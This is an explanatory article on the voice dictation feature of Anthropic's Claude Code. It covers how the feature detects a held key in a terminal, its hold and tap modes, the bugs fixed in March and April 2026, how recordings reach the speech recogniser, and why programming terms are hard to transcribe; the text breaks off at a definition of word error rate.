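# Voice mode in Claude Code: how spoken instructions to Anthropic's coding agent work

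## What Anthropic announced in March 2026

Claude Code is a program from the American AI company Anthropic that writes and changes software on request. Users ordinarily type their requests, but on 3 March 2026 Anthropic began letting a small share of them speak instead, a feature it called "voice mode". The company's documentation now calls it "voice dictation", which fits better because the software converts speech into text, enters it where users would otherwise type, and answers in writing.

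### What Claude Code does with a typed request

Anthropic's *Overview* defines Claude Code as a tool that reads a codebase (the source files of a project), edits files and runs commands. This makes it a coding agent, an AI model that uses tools to carry out a programming task in several steps, whereas a simpler assistant would only suggest text for the programmer to copy. Claude Code runs in code editors, a desktop app, a browser and the terminal, a text window in which a user types commands and programs print their output. The voice feature belongs mainly to the terminal version. The user's instruction is called the prompt, and the field for writing it is the prompt box.

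A language model by itself can only produce text. Claude Code gives the model tools for searching, reading, editing and running things, and returns each tool's result to the model, which picks the next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this cycle into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. A question about the code may need only the first phase, while fixing a bug usually takes several rounds of all three.

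One of Anthropic's examples is "fix the failing tests". Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. The table below lists the steps Anthropic says Claude might take. It also shows whether Claude Code, by default, would have asked the user before each step when the voice feature came out.

| Step | Did it ask first, in March 2026? |
| :--- | :--- |
| Run the tests to see which ones fail | Yes |
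| Read the error messages | No |
| Search the project for the relevant files | No |
| Read those files | No |
| Edit the files to fix the fault | Yes |
| Run the tests again to check the fix | Yes, unless the user had waived the question |

Suppose one test checks that the login page refuses an empty password, but the code accepts it. Claude Code finds the function responsible and works out a change, perhaps one extra line. It shows the user the change with a permission prompt and waits for an answer. If the user selects "Yes", Claude Code edits the file, and it may show another permission prompt before running the tests again.

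In March 2026, Claude Code's default settings required approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Reading and searching were exempt under rules Anthropic had published in 2025, and users could tell the program to stop asking. That waiver was permanent within the project for a command and lasted until the end of the session for edits.

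Three weeks after the voice feature, Anthropic introduced an "auto" setting, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists auto as the default for terminal sessions from version 2.1.283 onward. A user may now complete the login repair without seeing any permission prompts, while the same repair could bring up three in March 2026.

Speech is used only before the first step of this sequence, when the user composes the prompt. The steps then run as they would for a typed prompt.

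### The post and the press reports

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, announced the feature on the social network X on Tuesday 3 March. Çelebi (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out new Voice Mode for Claude Code assistant*, reproduced the post, which is only a few sentences long. Voice mode was live for "~5% of users", and the share would grow over the coming weeks. Users with access would see a note on the welcome screen, and could then type `/voice` to turn the feature on. (In Claude Code a word after a slash is a command to the program itself, not a request to the model.)

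Anthropic's release notes are consistent with a staged release, in which a few users get a feature before others do. Anthropic announced voice mode on 3 March, but the release notes have no entry for that date, and the entries for 28 February and 4 March contain nothing about voice. Voice first appears in the 5 March entry, when Anthropic added ten languages to speech recognition for a total of twenty. The feature was therefore probably already in the program, and Anthropic only had to switch it on for particular accounts.

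Claude Code was already large and growing fast when Anthropic added voice mode. In February, Anthropic said the product's run-rate revenue (its current income projected over a full year) was above $2.5 billion, double the level at the start of 2026. Weekly users had also doubled since January.

News sites covered the post within a day. Hall explained in *Anthropic adding voice mode to Claude Code in gradual rollout* that the user holds down the space bar to talk and releases it to send. Çelebi and *Anthropic rolls out voice mode for Claude Code to developers* (TechBriefly, 2026) illustrated the feature with the same spoken command, "refactor the authentication middleware". Refactoring code means reorganising it without changing what it does. Authentication middleware is the part of a web application that checks who is making a request before the rest of the application handles it.

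The example is a fair one, because people already typed requests like it. Anthropic's *Quickstart*, a guide for beginners, includes a similar typed request to refactor an authentication module in a specified programming style. The press's version leaves out what the refactoring is meant to achieve, so Claude would have to guess or ask, and *Quickstart* advises users to be specific. Speaking doesn't fix a vague request, but it may make a longer, more exact one less tedious to give. Whether people say more than they would type would need to be tested.

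Anthropic's *Voice dictation* gives an example that combines typing and speech. The user types "refactor the auth middleware to", then holds the space bar and says "use the new token validation helper". The user sends the result as one ordinary line of text, and its wording doesn't show which half was spoken.

Early reports by TechBriefly and Çelebi said the feature's limits were unclear; Çelebi was referring to usage caps and technical constraints. Neither could establish whether Anthropic had built the speech technology itself or bought it from a voice software company such as ElevenLabs. Both noted that Anthropic had not answered a request for comment from the technology news site TechCrunch.

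It was reasonable to raise ElevenLabs, because when Anthropic gave its Claude chatbot a voice mode in May 2025, Willison (2025), in *Using voice mode on Claude Mobile Apps*, pointed to a notice in which Anthropic listed the company as a supplier. However, that notice concerned a different product and does not show whether Claude Code uses ElevenLabs. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code sends recordings to Anthropic's servers for transcription, but the documentation does not name the maker of the speech recogniser that runs there.

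### Why the name suggested a conversation

The name "voice mode" is misleading mainly because, by March 2026, Anthropic had already used it for ten months for a different feature in the Claude apps. That feature lets a person hold a spoken conversation with Claude, which answers aloud. TechBriefly and Çelebi both mentioned it in their reports on Claude Code, and a reader could easily conclude that the coding agent could now do the same.

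Anthropic's announcement blurred the difference between dictation and voice mode, which the company explains in *Use voice mode*, a help page for its apps. Dictation converts speech to text, so a user can write prompts by speaking. Voice mode is "a full two-way conversation" in which Claude speaks back. Under those definitions, the Claude Code feature is dictation, because the user's speech becomes text in the prompt box and Claude replies in text on the screen.

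Until then, the name "voice mode" had stood for spoken conversation, which differs from dictation in more than the use of a synthetic voice. In a conversation, the software has to detect when the speaker has finished and handle interruptions, and the user can look away from the screen. With dictation, the user decides when a recording starts, can correct the transcript before sending it (in the default setting), and must read the answer. This may well suit program code better, since file names and changed lines are easier to check by eye than by ear.

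Anthropic has moved gradually from the name "voice mode" to the more accurate "voice dictation", and the change is unfinished. Its March 2026 release notes use "Voice STT" (speech-to-text) on 5 March, "voice input" on 10 March, and both "dictation language" and "voice mode" on 14 March. Anthropic's digest of later versions, 2.1.86 to 2.1.91, went back to "Voice mode". The documentation page is now titled *Voice dictation* and uses that term throughout its explanations, but a user who types `/voice` still sees "Voice mode enabled", and several error messages also begin with the old name.

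In the Claude apps, "voice mode" still means spoken conversation. Anthropic's July announcement, *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (2026), covers only that use. People searching for help with Claude's voice mode can therefore find instructions for either product.

### Whether it is hands-free

TechBriefly wrote that the launch brought "hands-free, conversational workflows" to Claude Code, and Çelebi wrote of "hands-free interaction". Shihipar's post uses neither phrase. Hall's report from the day of the announcement describes holding down the space bar, which is not hands-free.

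"Hands-free mode" has a stricter meaning in Anthropic's Claude apps, where Claude listens continuously and responds when the speaker pauses. The apps' alternative is push-to-talk, in which the user holds a button while speaking. Claude Code's default, hold mode, is also push-to-talk, with the user holding a key to record. In tap mode, the user presses a key once to start recording and again to stop and send the prompt. Neither mode is hands-free in the apps' sense, because Claude Code doesn't start recording when it hears a voice.

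Hall said that releasing the key sends the prompt. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the transcript by default stays in the prompt box until the user presses Enter. Anthropic may have changed the behaviour after launch, or Hall may have simplified it. Users can now change a setting so that releasing the key sends the prompt, provided the transcript is at least three words long.

Permission prompts were the bigger obstacle in March. Under the default settings at the time, a user who said "fix the failing tests" might have had to approve the first test run, the edit and the second test run. Anthropic documents dictation for entering text into text fields, not for answering these prompts. Until a fix on 14 March, a bug in voice mode could also block the keypresses a user needed to answer an open prompt.

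The description is still inaccurate, but less so than it was then. With auto as the starting setting, most approvals disappear, and with automatic sending switched on, a programmer can make a spoken request by holding down one key. This helps programmers who have sore wrists or a long explanation to give. A programmer who cannot press a key would still need other software to start each recording.

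## How a recording starts and stops

In hold mode, Claude Code has to detect when the space bar is pressed and released. A desktop program can get this information from the operating system, but a program in a terminal normally receives only the characters that the keys produce. Claude Code therefore has to infer from a run of spaces whether someone is holding the bar, and many of the feature's quirks and early bugs result from this.

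### What a terminal reports about a key

Terminal windows still encode keys much as the text terminals of the 1970s did. When a user presses the space bar, the terminal sends the program the number 32, the code for a space. If the user holds it down, the operating system waits a moment and then repeats the key, so the terminal sends 32 repeatedly. When the user releases the bar, the terminal sends nothing.

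According to *Comprehensive keyboard handling in terminals*, a terminal in its default mode sends a key's first press and its repeats in the same form and doesn't send releases at all. Many terminal programs have run into this limit, and Kovid Goyal, who wrote the kitty terminal, published the keyboard protocol specified in that document in 2021 partly to remove it. In the default mode, five spaces from a held space bar differ from five taps only in how fast they arrive. Claude Code relies on that difference, and Anthropic explains that it detects rapid key-repeat events and treats them as a held key.

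Under kitty's protocol, a program can have the terminal report key presses, repeats and releases separately. Releasing the space bar would then produce a short code containing 32 for the key and 3 for the release. But keys that type text, including the space bar, are reported this way only if the program also has the terminal send codes instead of text for every key. The program then has to handle all ordinary typing as codes too.

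Many users also had terminals without the protocol. Five days before Anthropic announced voice mode, its model Claude (2026) surveyed terminal support in a post for a developer's blog, written at the developer's request. Kitty, Ghostty, Alacritty and iTerm2 supported the full protocol without configuration. Apple's Terminal, which comes with every Mac, did not support it, and neither did GNOME Terminal or any released version of Windows Terminal.

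Claude Code uses part of the protocol where it can. Anthropic's *Changelog* for 26 March lists a fix for terminals that stayed in the enhanced keyboard mode after Claude Code exited. However, Anthropic's documentation describes only the key-repeat method for detecting a held space bar, probably because almost every terminal passes on repeats, so one method works for nearly everyone.

### Hold mode

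Once a user turns dictation on, it stays on in later sessions. A single tap of the space bar must still type a space, so Claude Code waits for several quick repeats of the key before it starts recording. Anthropic calls this wait the warm-up, and during it the line below the prompt box reads "keep holding…".

During the warm-up, Claude Code cannot yet tell a held spacebar from someone typing spaces, so the first couple of spaces appear in the prompt box. Once it starts recording, it deletes them and changes the message to "listening…". A user who starts talking as soon as they press the key may lose the first word, because recording has not started yet.

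The release notes give a rough idea of how long the warm-up lasts. On 5 March Anthropic fixed a bug that had shown "all 5 spaces" in the prompt box instead of the intended two or so. Five spaces seems to have been the threshold at the time, though Anthropic doesn't state one. The wait also includes the operating system's delay before a held key begins to repeat, which depends on the user's keyboard settings.

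During recording, the cursor becomes a bar that rises and falls with the loudness of the microphone signal, and the user's words appear in dimmed text as they speak. Releasing the space bar ends the recording, and the text changes to normal type once the transcript is final. Claude Code inserts the transcript at the cursor and leaves the cursor at the end of the new text. The user can then type, hold the space bar again to record more, or move the cursor and dictate elsewhere in the prompt.

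In a terminal that doesn't report key releases, the program has to treat a gap in the repeated spaces as the moment the user let go of the key.

Esc or Ctrl+C cancels a recording. Claude Code then discards the transcript and restores the prompt to what it was before, unless the user has edited or sent it in the meantime. Normally, Esc interrupts Claude's response and Ctrl+C clears the prompt, or quits the program if pressed twice, but a press that cancels a recording does none of these things. The user can still cancel after releasing the space bar, until the transcript is ready.

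In hold mode, a user with dictation on can't hold the space bar to type a row of spaces, for example to indent a line. Holding the bar starts a recording only where it would otherwise type spaces. In the transcript viewer, where users read back through the conversation, the bar turns the page. In vim mode, which imitates the text editor Vim, it acts as a command unless the user is inserting text.

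A more serious limit is that Claude Code cannot detect a held space bar when key repeat is switched off in the operating system. Some people switch it off because they cannot lift a finger quickly enough to avoid doubled letters. According to Anthropic, the symptom is that one or two spaces appear in the prompt box and then nothing happens. If spaces keep appearing, dictation is probably off. Anthropic advises people without key repeat to use tap mode.

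### A sentence half typed and half spoken

Hold mode suits prompts that mix plain English with names that are awkward to say aloud. Suppose a programmer wants the login page to refuse an empty password. The code is in `login_form.py`, and the test is in `test_login.py`. The underscores make those names easier to type than to say, but the instruction between them is easy to say. In the table, each ␣ stands for a stray space from the warm-up.

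| What the user does | Text in the prompt box | Message below it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Types the beginning, ending with a space | In login_form.py, | |
| Holds the space bar | In login_form.py, ␣␣ | keep holding… |
| Keeps holding | In login_form.py, | listening… |
| Says "refuse an empty password" | In login_form.py, refuse an empty password (spoken words dimmed) | listening… |
| Lets go | In login_form.py, refuse an empty password | |
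| Types the rest | In login_form.py, refuse an empty password, then run test_login.py | |

Nothing has gone to Claude at this point. The user can read the line, correct it and press Enter.

### Choosing another key

Since 7 March, four days after the announcement, users have been able to move dictation to a different key. They do this in a file called `keybindings.json`, where the name of the action is `voice:pushToTalk`:

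```json
{
  "bindings": [
    {
      "context": "Chat",
      "bindings": { "meta+k": "voice:pushToTalk" }
    }
  ]
}
```

Only one key can trigger the action at a time, so this entry also returns the space bar to ordinary typing. Hold mode and tap mode use the same key.

Meta is the Alt key, or Option on a Mac. In a terminal's default encoding, pressing meta+k sends the number 27, which marks the combination as a command, and then 107, which is the letter k. Meta+k doesn't type anything, so recording can start on the first press, with no warm-up to check whether the user meant to type and no stray characters to delete. The combination also works in the transcript viewer and throughout vim mode, where the space bar does other things.

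Using meta+k simplifies only the start of a recording. A terminal in its default mode doesn't report the release of meta+k either, so in hold mode the end of the recording still depends on key repeats. The program also has to allow for the pause before the first repeat, when a held combination looks the same as a tapped one.

Mac users may need to change a setting first. Option normally types special characters in Apple's Terminal, and as Claude explains, the user has to set the program to treat the key as Meta. This removes the usual way of typing characters such as ñ and ü, so someone who writes in Spanish or German may prefer a different terminal or a key combination with Ctrl.

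Anthropic advises against binding a plain letter such as v in hold mode, because the letter would appear in the prompt during the warm-up, just as spaces do. Most keys work in tap mode. Caps Lock works in neither mode because it doesn't reach programs in a terminal, and Claude Code shows an error if a user tries to bind it.

### Tap mode

A user selects tap mode with `/voice tap`. One press starts the recording and another stops it, so this mode doesn't need key repeat and has no warm-up. It is also easier on the hand during a long explanation. Anthropic's release notes up to 18 April don't mention tap mode, so it was probably added after the launch period.

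The space bar also types spaces, and tap mode cannot use a long press to separate the two functions. A tap therefore starts a recording only when the prompt box is empty, where a space would rarely be useful. If the box contains text, a tap types a space. The login example above would not work with the space bar in tap mode, because the user had already typed a file name.

After the first tap, the message below the box reads "● REC · tap to send". The next tap ends the recording whatever the box contains, since the live transcript has been adding text to it. Claude Code then inserts the final transcript and, if it has at least three words, sends it. A shorter transcript stays in the box unsent.

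The three-word rule is meant to keep accidental taps from sending Claude a stray word. It also holds back some deliberate prompts. "Run the tests" goes straight to Claude, while "run tests" stays in the box until the user presses Enter. Tapping the space bar again only adds a space, because the box is no longer empty.

Claude Code counts individual words in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, so the minimum word count for sending works in those languages too. A program that relied on spaces would count a whole Japanese sentence as one word and never send it.

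Recording in tap mode stops by itself after 15 seconds of silence or two minutes in total, so the microphone doesn't stay on if someone forgets the second tap. The two-minute limit may cut off a programmer who is talking through a complicated design. Anthropic explains what happens to the words after an automatic stop only for its VS Code editor extension, which has the same time limits. That extension leaves the recognised words in the prompt box without sending them.

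### When Claude Code sends the prompt without Enter

The setting that makes hold mode send the prompt on release is called `autoSubmit`. It belongs with the other voice options in the user's settings file:

```json
{
  "voice": {
    "enabled": true,
    "mode": "hold",
    "autoSubmit": true
  }
}
```

There are thus two ways to send a dictated prompt without pressing Enter, and the three-word minimum applies to both.

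| Mode | What ends the recording | Does this also send the prompt? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Hold mode, as installed | Letting go of the key | No, the user presses Enter |
| Hold mode with `autoSubmit` | Letting go of the key | Yes, if the transcript has at least three words |
| Tap mode | A second tap | Yes, if the transcript has at least three words |

The minimum protects against stray taps but not against misheard words, since a wrong sentence can easily be three words long.

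According to Hall's launch-day account, letting go of the key sends the prompt. In hold mode today, that happens only if the user has turned on `autoSubmit`, and the release notes suggest that it wasn't the default in March either. On 5 March, two days after the announcement, Anthropic fixed a bug in which the moving cursor covered the next letter when a user was "dictating mid-input". Dictating into the middle of a prompt makes most sense if the text stays there afterwards, so that the user can check how the pieces join. The notes up to 18 April also contain no change to what happens when the user lets go of the key, and no mention of `autoSubmit`. Hall's account was therefore probably a simplification, although the notes don't show exactly how the program behaved on the first day.

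The description does fit dictation in the Claude phone app, where the user holds the microphone button while talking and lets go to send, according to Anthropic's *How to choose between voice mode and dictation*. In the desktop app, the user sends the text as a separate step. The same gesture therefore has different results in the phone app and in a terminal.

### Key faults in March and April 2026

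Between 5 March and 9 April, Anthropic put out at least seven releases that fixed faults in how Claude Code handles the dictation key. In most of these faults, Claude Code either added spaces from the held key to the user's text or discarded keypresses that the user had meant to type.

Anthropic had to fix leaked characters several times. Holding the space bar can produce dozens of spaces within seconds, and Claude Code has to discard nearly all of them. Anthropic corrected the five visible spaces on 5 March, and on 26 March it announced that holding the voice key "no longer leaks characters into the text input". The same fix made transcripts appear at the correct position in the prompt. On 9 April, Anthropic fixed a bug that made dozens of spaces appear when a user held the key again while Claude Code was still processing the previous transcript.

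Voice mode also had the opposite problem, in which keys stopped working. Until a fix on 25 March, the space bar could fail to type spaces for up to three seconds after the user released it. Hold mode is good for mixing speech and typing, but someone who dictated half a sentence and then typed "and then test it" could have ended up with "andthentestit". Anthropic doesn't give the cause, but this fault would be expected in a program that has to discard spaces during a recording and gets no signal when the key is released. An earlier bug, fixed on 5 March, left the space bar stuck when voice failed to start. The bug that blocked answers to permission prompts until 14 March also affected the editor for Claude's plans.

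Holding the space bar failed to start a recording for some Chinese, Japanese and Korean users. They often type through an input method, a program that turns keystrokes into characters. Some input methods produce a full-width space, which is as wide as a Chinese character and has a different code from the ordinary space. When holding the bar sent a run of these spaces, Claude Code did not start recording. Anthropic fixed this on 25 March, nearly three weeks after the release notes first listed 20 dictation languages. Japanese and Korean are both on Anthropic's list, so the fault affected people whose languages were already supported.

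Key combinations such as meta+k avoid the confusion between text and commands, but they did not work reliably at first. Until 17 March, users had to hold down some of them, such as Ctrl+K, when a press should have started recording at once. Others did not start a recording until a fix on 1 April, so users had to press them again or go back to the space bar.

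## From the microphone to text in the prompt

Once a key press starts a recording, the sound passes through the operating system and Claude Code's recording module, then over the internet to Anthropic's servers. A speech recogniser there turns it into text, and no transcription happens on the user's computer. A fault at any point looks much the same to the user, who speaks and sees no words. Several of Anthropic's fixes in 2026 only made the error messages more exact.

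### Getting sound from the microphone

When a user first types `/voice`, Claude Code checks the microphone. On a Mac, this opens the system's permission window if the terminal has never had microphone access. The permission applies to the terminal app, not to Claude Code, so a user who switches from Apple's Terminal to iTerm2 has to grant it again. Windows has one microphone switch for desktop apps.

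Some Mac users never saw the window asking for microphone permission. According to Anthropic's release notes, the Mac program lacked an entitlement until 12 March. This is a label that tells macOS the program may request microphone access. Without it, dictation failed with no message if the terminal didn't already have permission. Anthropic fixed a similar fault on Macs with Apple's own chips on 1 April. A terminal can also be missing from the Mac's list of apps that may record, which leaves the user no switch to turn on. To fix this, the user can run `tccutil reset Microphone` followed by the terminal's identifier, then quit and reopen the terminal. Anthropic warns that running the command without an identifier removes microphone access from every app on the Mac, including one in use for a video call.

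Claude Code records through a native module, compiled code that calls the operating system's sound functions directly. If the module can't load on Linux, Claude Code falls back to one of two recording programs, `arecord` or `rec`. `arecord` comes with the utilities for ALSA, the part of Linux that runs sound cards, and `rec` comes with SoX, an audio toolkit. If the computer has neither, `/voice` prints the command that installs one.

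Windows users who run Claude Code inside WSL, a Linux environment within Windows, need an extra step if they record through SoX. WSL has no sound card for ALSA to find. It passes sound through a different system, PulseAudio, and the standard SoX package doesn't include the part that connects to it. Users therefore have to install two packages:

```
sudo apt install sox libsox-fmt-pulse
```

The older WSL1 has no route for sound at all, and Anthropic tells its users to run Claude Code in Windows itself.

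In the first weeks, dictation could also delay people who only meant to type, because it stays on from one session to the next once they have tried it. On 7 March Anthropic fixed a start-up freeze of five to eight seconds on Macs that had just woken from sleep. Claude Code had been waiting for the Mac's sound system to get ready on its main thread, which also handles typing and the screen. Another start-up freeze, of one to eight seconds, remained until 25 March. It happened because Claude Code loaded the audio module at start-up instead of waiting for the first recording.

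A later fault sometimes made Claude Code record only silence in sessions left open on a Mac, after the user plugged in a headset or otherwise changed the default microphone. *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.195*, NewReleases' copy of the notes for that version, lists the fix.

### Why dictation fails over SSH

Many programmers run Claude Code on a remote computer over SSH (Secure Shell), which sends their keystrokes to that computer and returns the text it prints. If someone at home uses a laptop to work on an office server, Claude Code runs on the server and looks for a microphone there. Servers rarely have one, and an ordinary SSH session doesn't carry sound from the laptop's microphone.

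Claude Code on the web has the same problem, because the program runs on a cloud machine and the browser only displays it. The extension for the VS Code editor also has this problem when the programmer uses it with SSH, GitHub Codespaces (cloud development machines) or Dev Containers. A container may run on the programmer's own laptop, but it is isolated and normally can't reach the laptop's sound devices.

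Anthropic mentions remote shells "with no audio passthrough" as a cause of failed recordings. A server that receives forwarded sound might therefore work, although Anthropic lists SSH sessions as unsupported. It is simpler to run Claude Code on the computer with the microphone. A programmer who has to work remotely can use a separate dictation program on the laptop, such as the one built into macOS or Windows, because SSH carries the text it types like any other typed input. But that program won't have the project's name, which Claude Code gives to its own recogniser.

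The error messages for these cases were poor at first. Until 25 March, Linux sound errors could scramble the display on a machine without audio hardware. Before version 2.1.195, users of such machines saw a message to install SoX even if they already had it. Claude Code now reports that SoX could not open a recording device.

### The connection to Anthropic's servers

Claude Code sends the sound over a WebSocket. An ordinary web exchange ends once the server responds to a request. A WebSocket starts with such a request, but the program and the server then keep the connection open so that either can send data at any time. This suits live dictation, in which sound travels to the server while text comes back.

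Some details of the exchange became public when Anthropic released Claude Code's source code by mistake, as Nolan (2026) reported on 31 March in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. An unauthorised copy, Tangled's *source dump of claude code*, contains the file that handles the speech connection. In that version, Claude Code sends the sound as binary data, along with two kinds of control message, `KeepAlive` and `CloseStream`. Their names suggest that the first keeps the connection open during a pause and the second marks the end of the recording. The server replies with messages called `TranscriptText` and `TranscriptEndpoint`. Anthropic may have changed any of this since March.

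A comment in the file also describes releasing the key "to stop and submit". This gives some support to Hall's launch-day account that releasing the key sent the prompt, though the programmer may have meant only that it submitted the recording.

Speech recognisers can work in two ways, both described in the documentation for OpenClaw, another AI assistant. In batch transcription, the program uploads a complete recording and receives one transcript. In streaming transcription, it sends the sound as it arrives and receives partial transcripts, then a final one. Claude Code uses streaming, so words appear while the user is still talking.

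A streaming recogniser produces text before the speaker has finished the sentence. Broadly, it divides the sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second, estimates which speech sounds or pieces of words they contain, and keeps several candidate sentences. It returns the most probable one so far. The text changes if further speech makes a different candidate more probable.

| What the user has said | Text in the prompt box |
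| :--- | :--- |
| "refactor the" | refactor the (dimmed) |
| "refactor the auth" | refactor the off (dimmed) |
| "refactor the auth middleware" | refactor the auth middleware (dimmed) |
| Nothing more, and has let go of the key | refactor the auth middleware (normal type) |

"Off" is a common word and sounds like "auth", so it is a sensible guess until "middleware" follows. A recogniser that waited for more speech before showing text would make fewer corrections, but the user would see nothing at first while speaking. Dimmed text is a compromise, since it shows that the microphone works and that the words may still change.

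Waiting for the final text also caused bugs. On 10 March, Anthropic fixed one that falsely reported that no speech had been detected, and another that put a transcript back in the prompt box after the user had sent it. The next day it fixed a problem on slow connections, where a recording started before the last one had finished processing could overlap with it and corrupt the voice session.

### When the connection fails

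One connection fault came from Anthropic's own protection against bots. Anthropic routes the traffic for all its products through Cloudflare, a company that also screens out automated visitors. One way to recognise them is by their TLS fingerprint. TLS is the encryption used on the web, and a program opens a TLS connection by listing the encryption methods it supports. Claude Code, a terminal program, sends a different list from Chrome's, so Cloudflare identified it as something other than a browser and refused some of its speech connections. Anthropic fixed this on 19 March.

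On 20 March it fixed two more faults. Audio did not recover after the server dropped a WebSocket without notice, and when Claude Code failed to reconnect, it displayed advice to check the network instead of the real error. Until 1 April, some Windows users saw the message "WebSocket upgrade rejected with HTTP 101". A server sends code 101 to accept a WebSocket, so Claude Code was reporting a successful connection as a refusal.

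The current messages separate the possible faults fairly well. The causes and remedies below are Anthropic's.

| Message | What went wrong | What to try |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Microphone access is denied | The operating system blocked the terminal | Allow the terminal or desktop apps in the privacy settings |
| No audio detected from microphone | The recording contained only silence | Choose another input device or raise its level |
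| Voice connection failed | The recording never reached the transcription service | Check the network |
| WebSocket upgrade rejected, with a status number | A server answered and refused | Sign in again with `/login`, then check for a VPN or proxy |
| No speech detected | Sound arrived, but the recogniser found no words | Move closer, reduce the noise, check the language |

A status code in the 400s usually means that the sign-in has expired, or that a proxy or bot filter responded in place of Anthropic's service. Claude Code doesn't retry after these errors because the result would be the same. After any other status, it retries once if the user is still recording.

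If the microphone fails three times within 10 seconds, Claude Code pauses dictation until 10 seconds after the first failure. For example, failures at 0, 4 and 8 seconds would cause a two-second pause. Before version 2.1.202, Claude Code counted only failures to start the microphone. It now also counts times when the recorder starts but stops without producing any sound.

The connection uses the person's Claude login, so login problems can interrupt dictation. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai* (2026) describes 90 minutes of login errors on 6 April that affected Claude Code and "voice mode", but doesn't make clear whether that means dictation or the spoken conversations in the Claude apps.

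### Why programming words are hard to recognise

General speech recognisers learn mostly from ordinary talk and favour the words common in it, so they can mishear programming terms. *Lost in Transcription* (Havare, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) collects such mistakes. "Async", a keyword for code that runs without making other code wait, was transcribed as "a sink", and "ASCII", the standard numbering of letters, as "ask key".

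Identifiers, the names that programmers invent for functions and variables, are even harder to recognise. They often join several words without spaces, and many exist in only one project, so the recogniser can't have learned them. The function name `getUserInfo` became "get your info" in one of the paper's examples and "get use run foe" in another, though a listener who knew the code would guess the name at once.

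Identifiers that are also ordinary English words cause a less obvious problem. *CodeVaani* (2025), which describes a voice assistant for people learning to program, reports that the widely used recogniser Whisper confused similar-sounding words when speakers used identifiers such as `map` and `sum`, particularly in sentences that mixed two languages. "Sum" and "some" sound identical, and although "some" is nearly always the right transcription in everyday speech, it may be wrong every time in a request about a spreadsheet function.

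Symbols often disappear or turn into words. Recognisers tended to drop "equal equal", the spoken form of `==`, which tests whether two values are the same. In one English question, `#include` came back as "cache include" because the recogniser misheard "hash". In another, the voice read the brackets in `realloc()` aloud, and the recogniser wrote "real lock open close parentheses".

Accents also cause transcription errors. Havare and colleagues give the example of "default", which may be transcribed as "de fall" when the speaker has a strong Marathi accent.

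### How hints can help

Anthropic says it has tuned transcription for coding vocabulary, and that Claude Code correctly recognises common terms such as "regex", "OAuth", "JSON" and "localhost". This first appears in the release notes on 10 March, a week after the announcement, as improved accuracy for development terms and repository names. People who tried the feature in its first days may therefore have had worse results than later users.

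Claude Code also automatically adds the names of the current project and git branch as recognition hints. Git tracks versions of code, and a branch is a separate line of work within it. Programmers often name a branch after the task. Someone repairing the login system on a branch called `auth-middleware` is likely to say both words, so the branch name is a useful hint. But Anthropic doesn't list the project's file or function names among the automatic hints, so they don't help with a name like `getUserInfo` unless it appears in the branch name.

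Anthropic has not disclosed how its recogniser uses the hints. A common method in speech recognition is to give each candidate text a score with two parts:

score = log P(text | audio) + λ log P(text | hints)

P(text | audio) is the probability of the text given the sound. P(text | hints) is its probability given the hint words, so a text that contains them gets a higher value. λ (lambda) sets how much the hints count. Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of whole sentences are tiny, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

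Suppose a programmer on the `auth-middleware` branch says "refactor the auth middleware". From the sound alone, the recogniser gives "off" a probability of 0.6 and "auth" 0.3. The hints give "off" 0.01 and "auth" 0.05. Later the programmer says "turn the cache off", more clearly, and the sound gives "off" 0.9 and "auth" 0.1. The hint probabilities don't change. This table shows the scores, using natural logarithms. The recogniser picks the word with the higher score, which is the one closer to zero.

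| λ | "refactor the **auth** middleware" | "turn the cache **off**" |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 0 (no hints) | auth −1.20, off −0.51: hears "off", wrong | auth −2.30, off −0.11: hears "off", right |
| 0.5 | auth −2.70, off −2.81: hears "auth", right | auth −3.80, off −2.41: hears "off", right |
| 2 | auth −7.20, off −9.72: hears "auth", right | auth −8.29, off −9.32: hears "auth", wrong |

A moderate weight corrects the first sentence and leaves the second unchanged. With too much weight, the recogniser starts to insert the branch name where nobody said it. In this example, any λ between about 0.43 and 1.37 gets both sentences right, but the range would differ for other words and voices. This is a reason to supply a few likely hints rather than every name in a large project, since each extra hint is another word the recogniser could insert by mistake.

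### Who makes the recogniser

The question that reporters raised at the launch is still open. They suggested ElevenLabs, which produces speech for Anthropic's chat app, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude uses ElevenLabs technology for speech features* (2025). But producing speech is the opposite of recognising it, and Willison asked at the time who was handling speech recognition.

Anthropic publishes a list of its subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data. A copy from 21 July 2026, kept by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to company policies, lists 20 companies, none of them for speech recognition. It lists ElevenLabs for text to speech in Claude for Work, Anthropic's business product.

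The best candidate for the recogniser's supplier is Deepgram, an American company that sells speech recognition to other businesses. A comment in Tangled's copy of the leaked code names Deepgram's Nova 3 model as a recogniser that Anthropic could switch on. The control messages also suggest Deepgram, since its streaming service uses messages called `KeepAlive` and `CloseStream`. Nova 3 also accepts hint words. According to a press release on Business Wire, this feature, called "keyterm prompting", works without retraining the model. A program would need this if its hints change with every project.

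Anthropic has confirmed that it has a business relationship with Deepgram, but not what the relationship is for. *Deepgram ships 4–10x more durable code with Claude*, Anthropic's customer story about Deepgram's use of Claude, says that Anthropic is one of Deepgram's top accounts and that Deepgram advises such accounts on specifications for GPUs, the processors that run AI models. Customers would want that advice if they ran Deepgram's models on their own machines. If Anthropic does so, Deepgram might never receive the recordings, which would explain why it isn't on the list of subprocessors.

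That explanation is a guess, and the leaked comment is limited evidence because it may have been out of date. According to another comment in the same file, only "ant builds", apparently versions for Anthropic's staff, could reach the speech connection, yet customers had been using dictation for four weeks when the code leaked. Anthropic may also have been able to switch on a recogniser it wasn't using. It had probably at least prepared to use Deepgram for dictation by March 2026. It is unknown whether Deepgram's model transcribes the recordings now, and Anthropic could replace it on the server without users noticing.

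### How accurate it is

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate. Someone compares the transcript with the words actually spoken and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). The rate is

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

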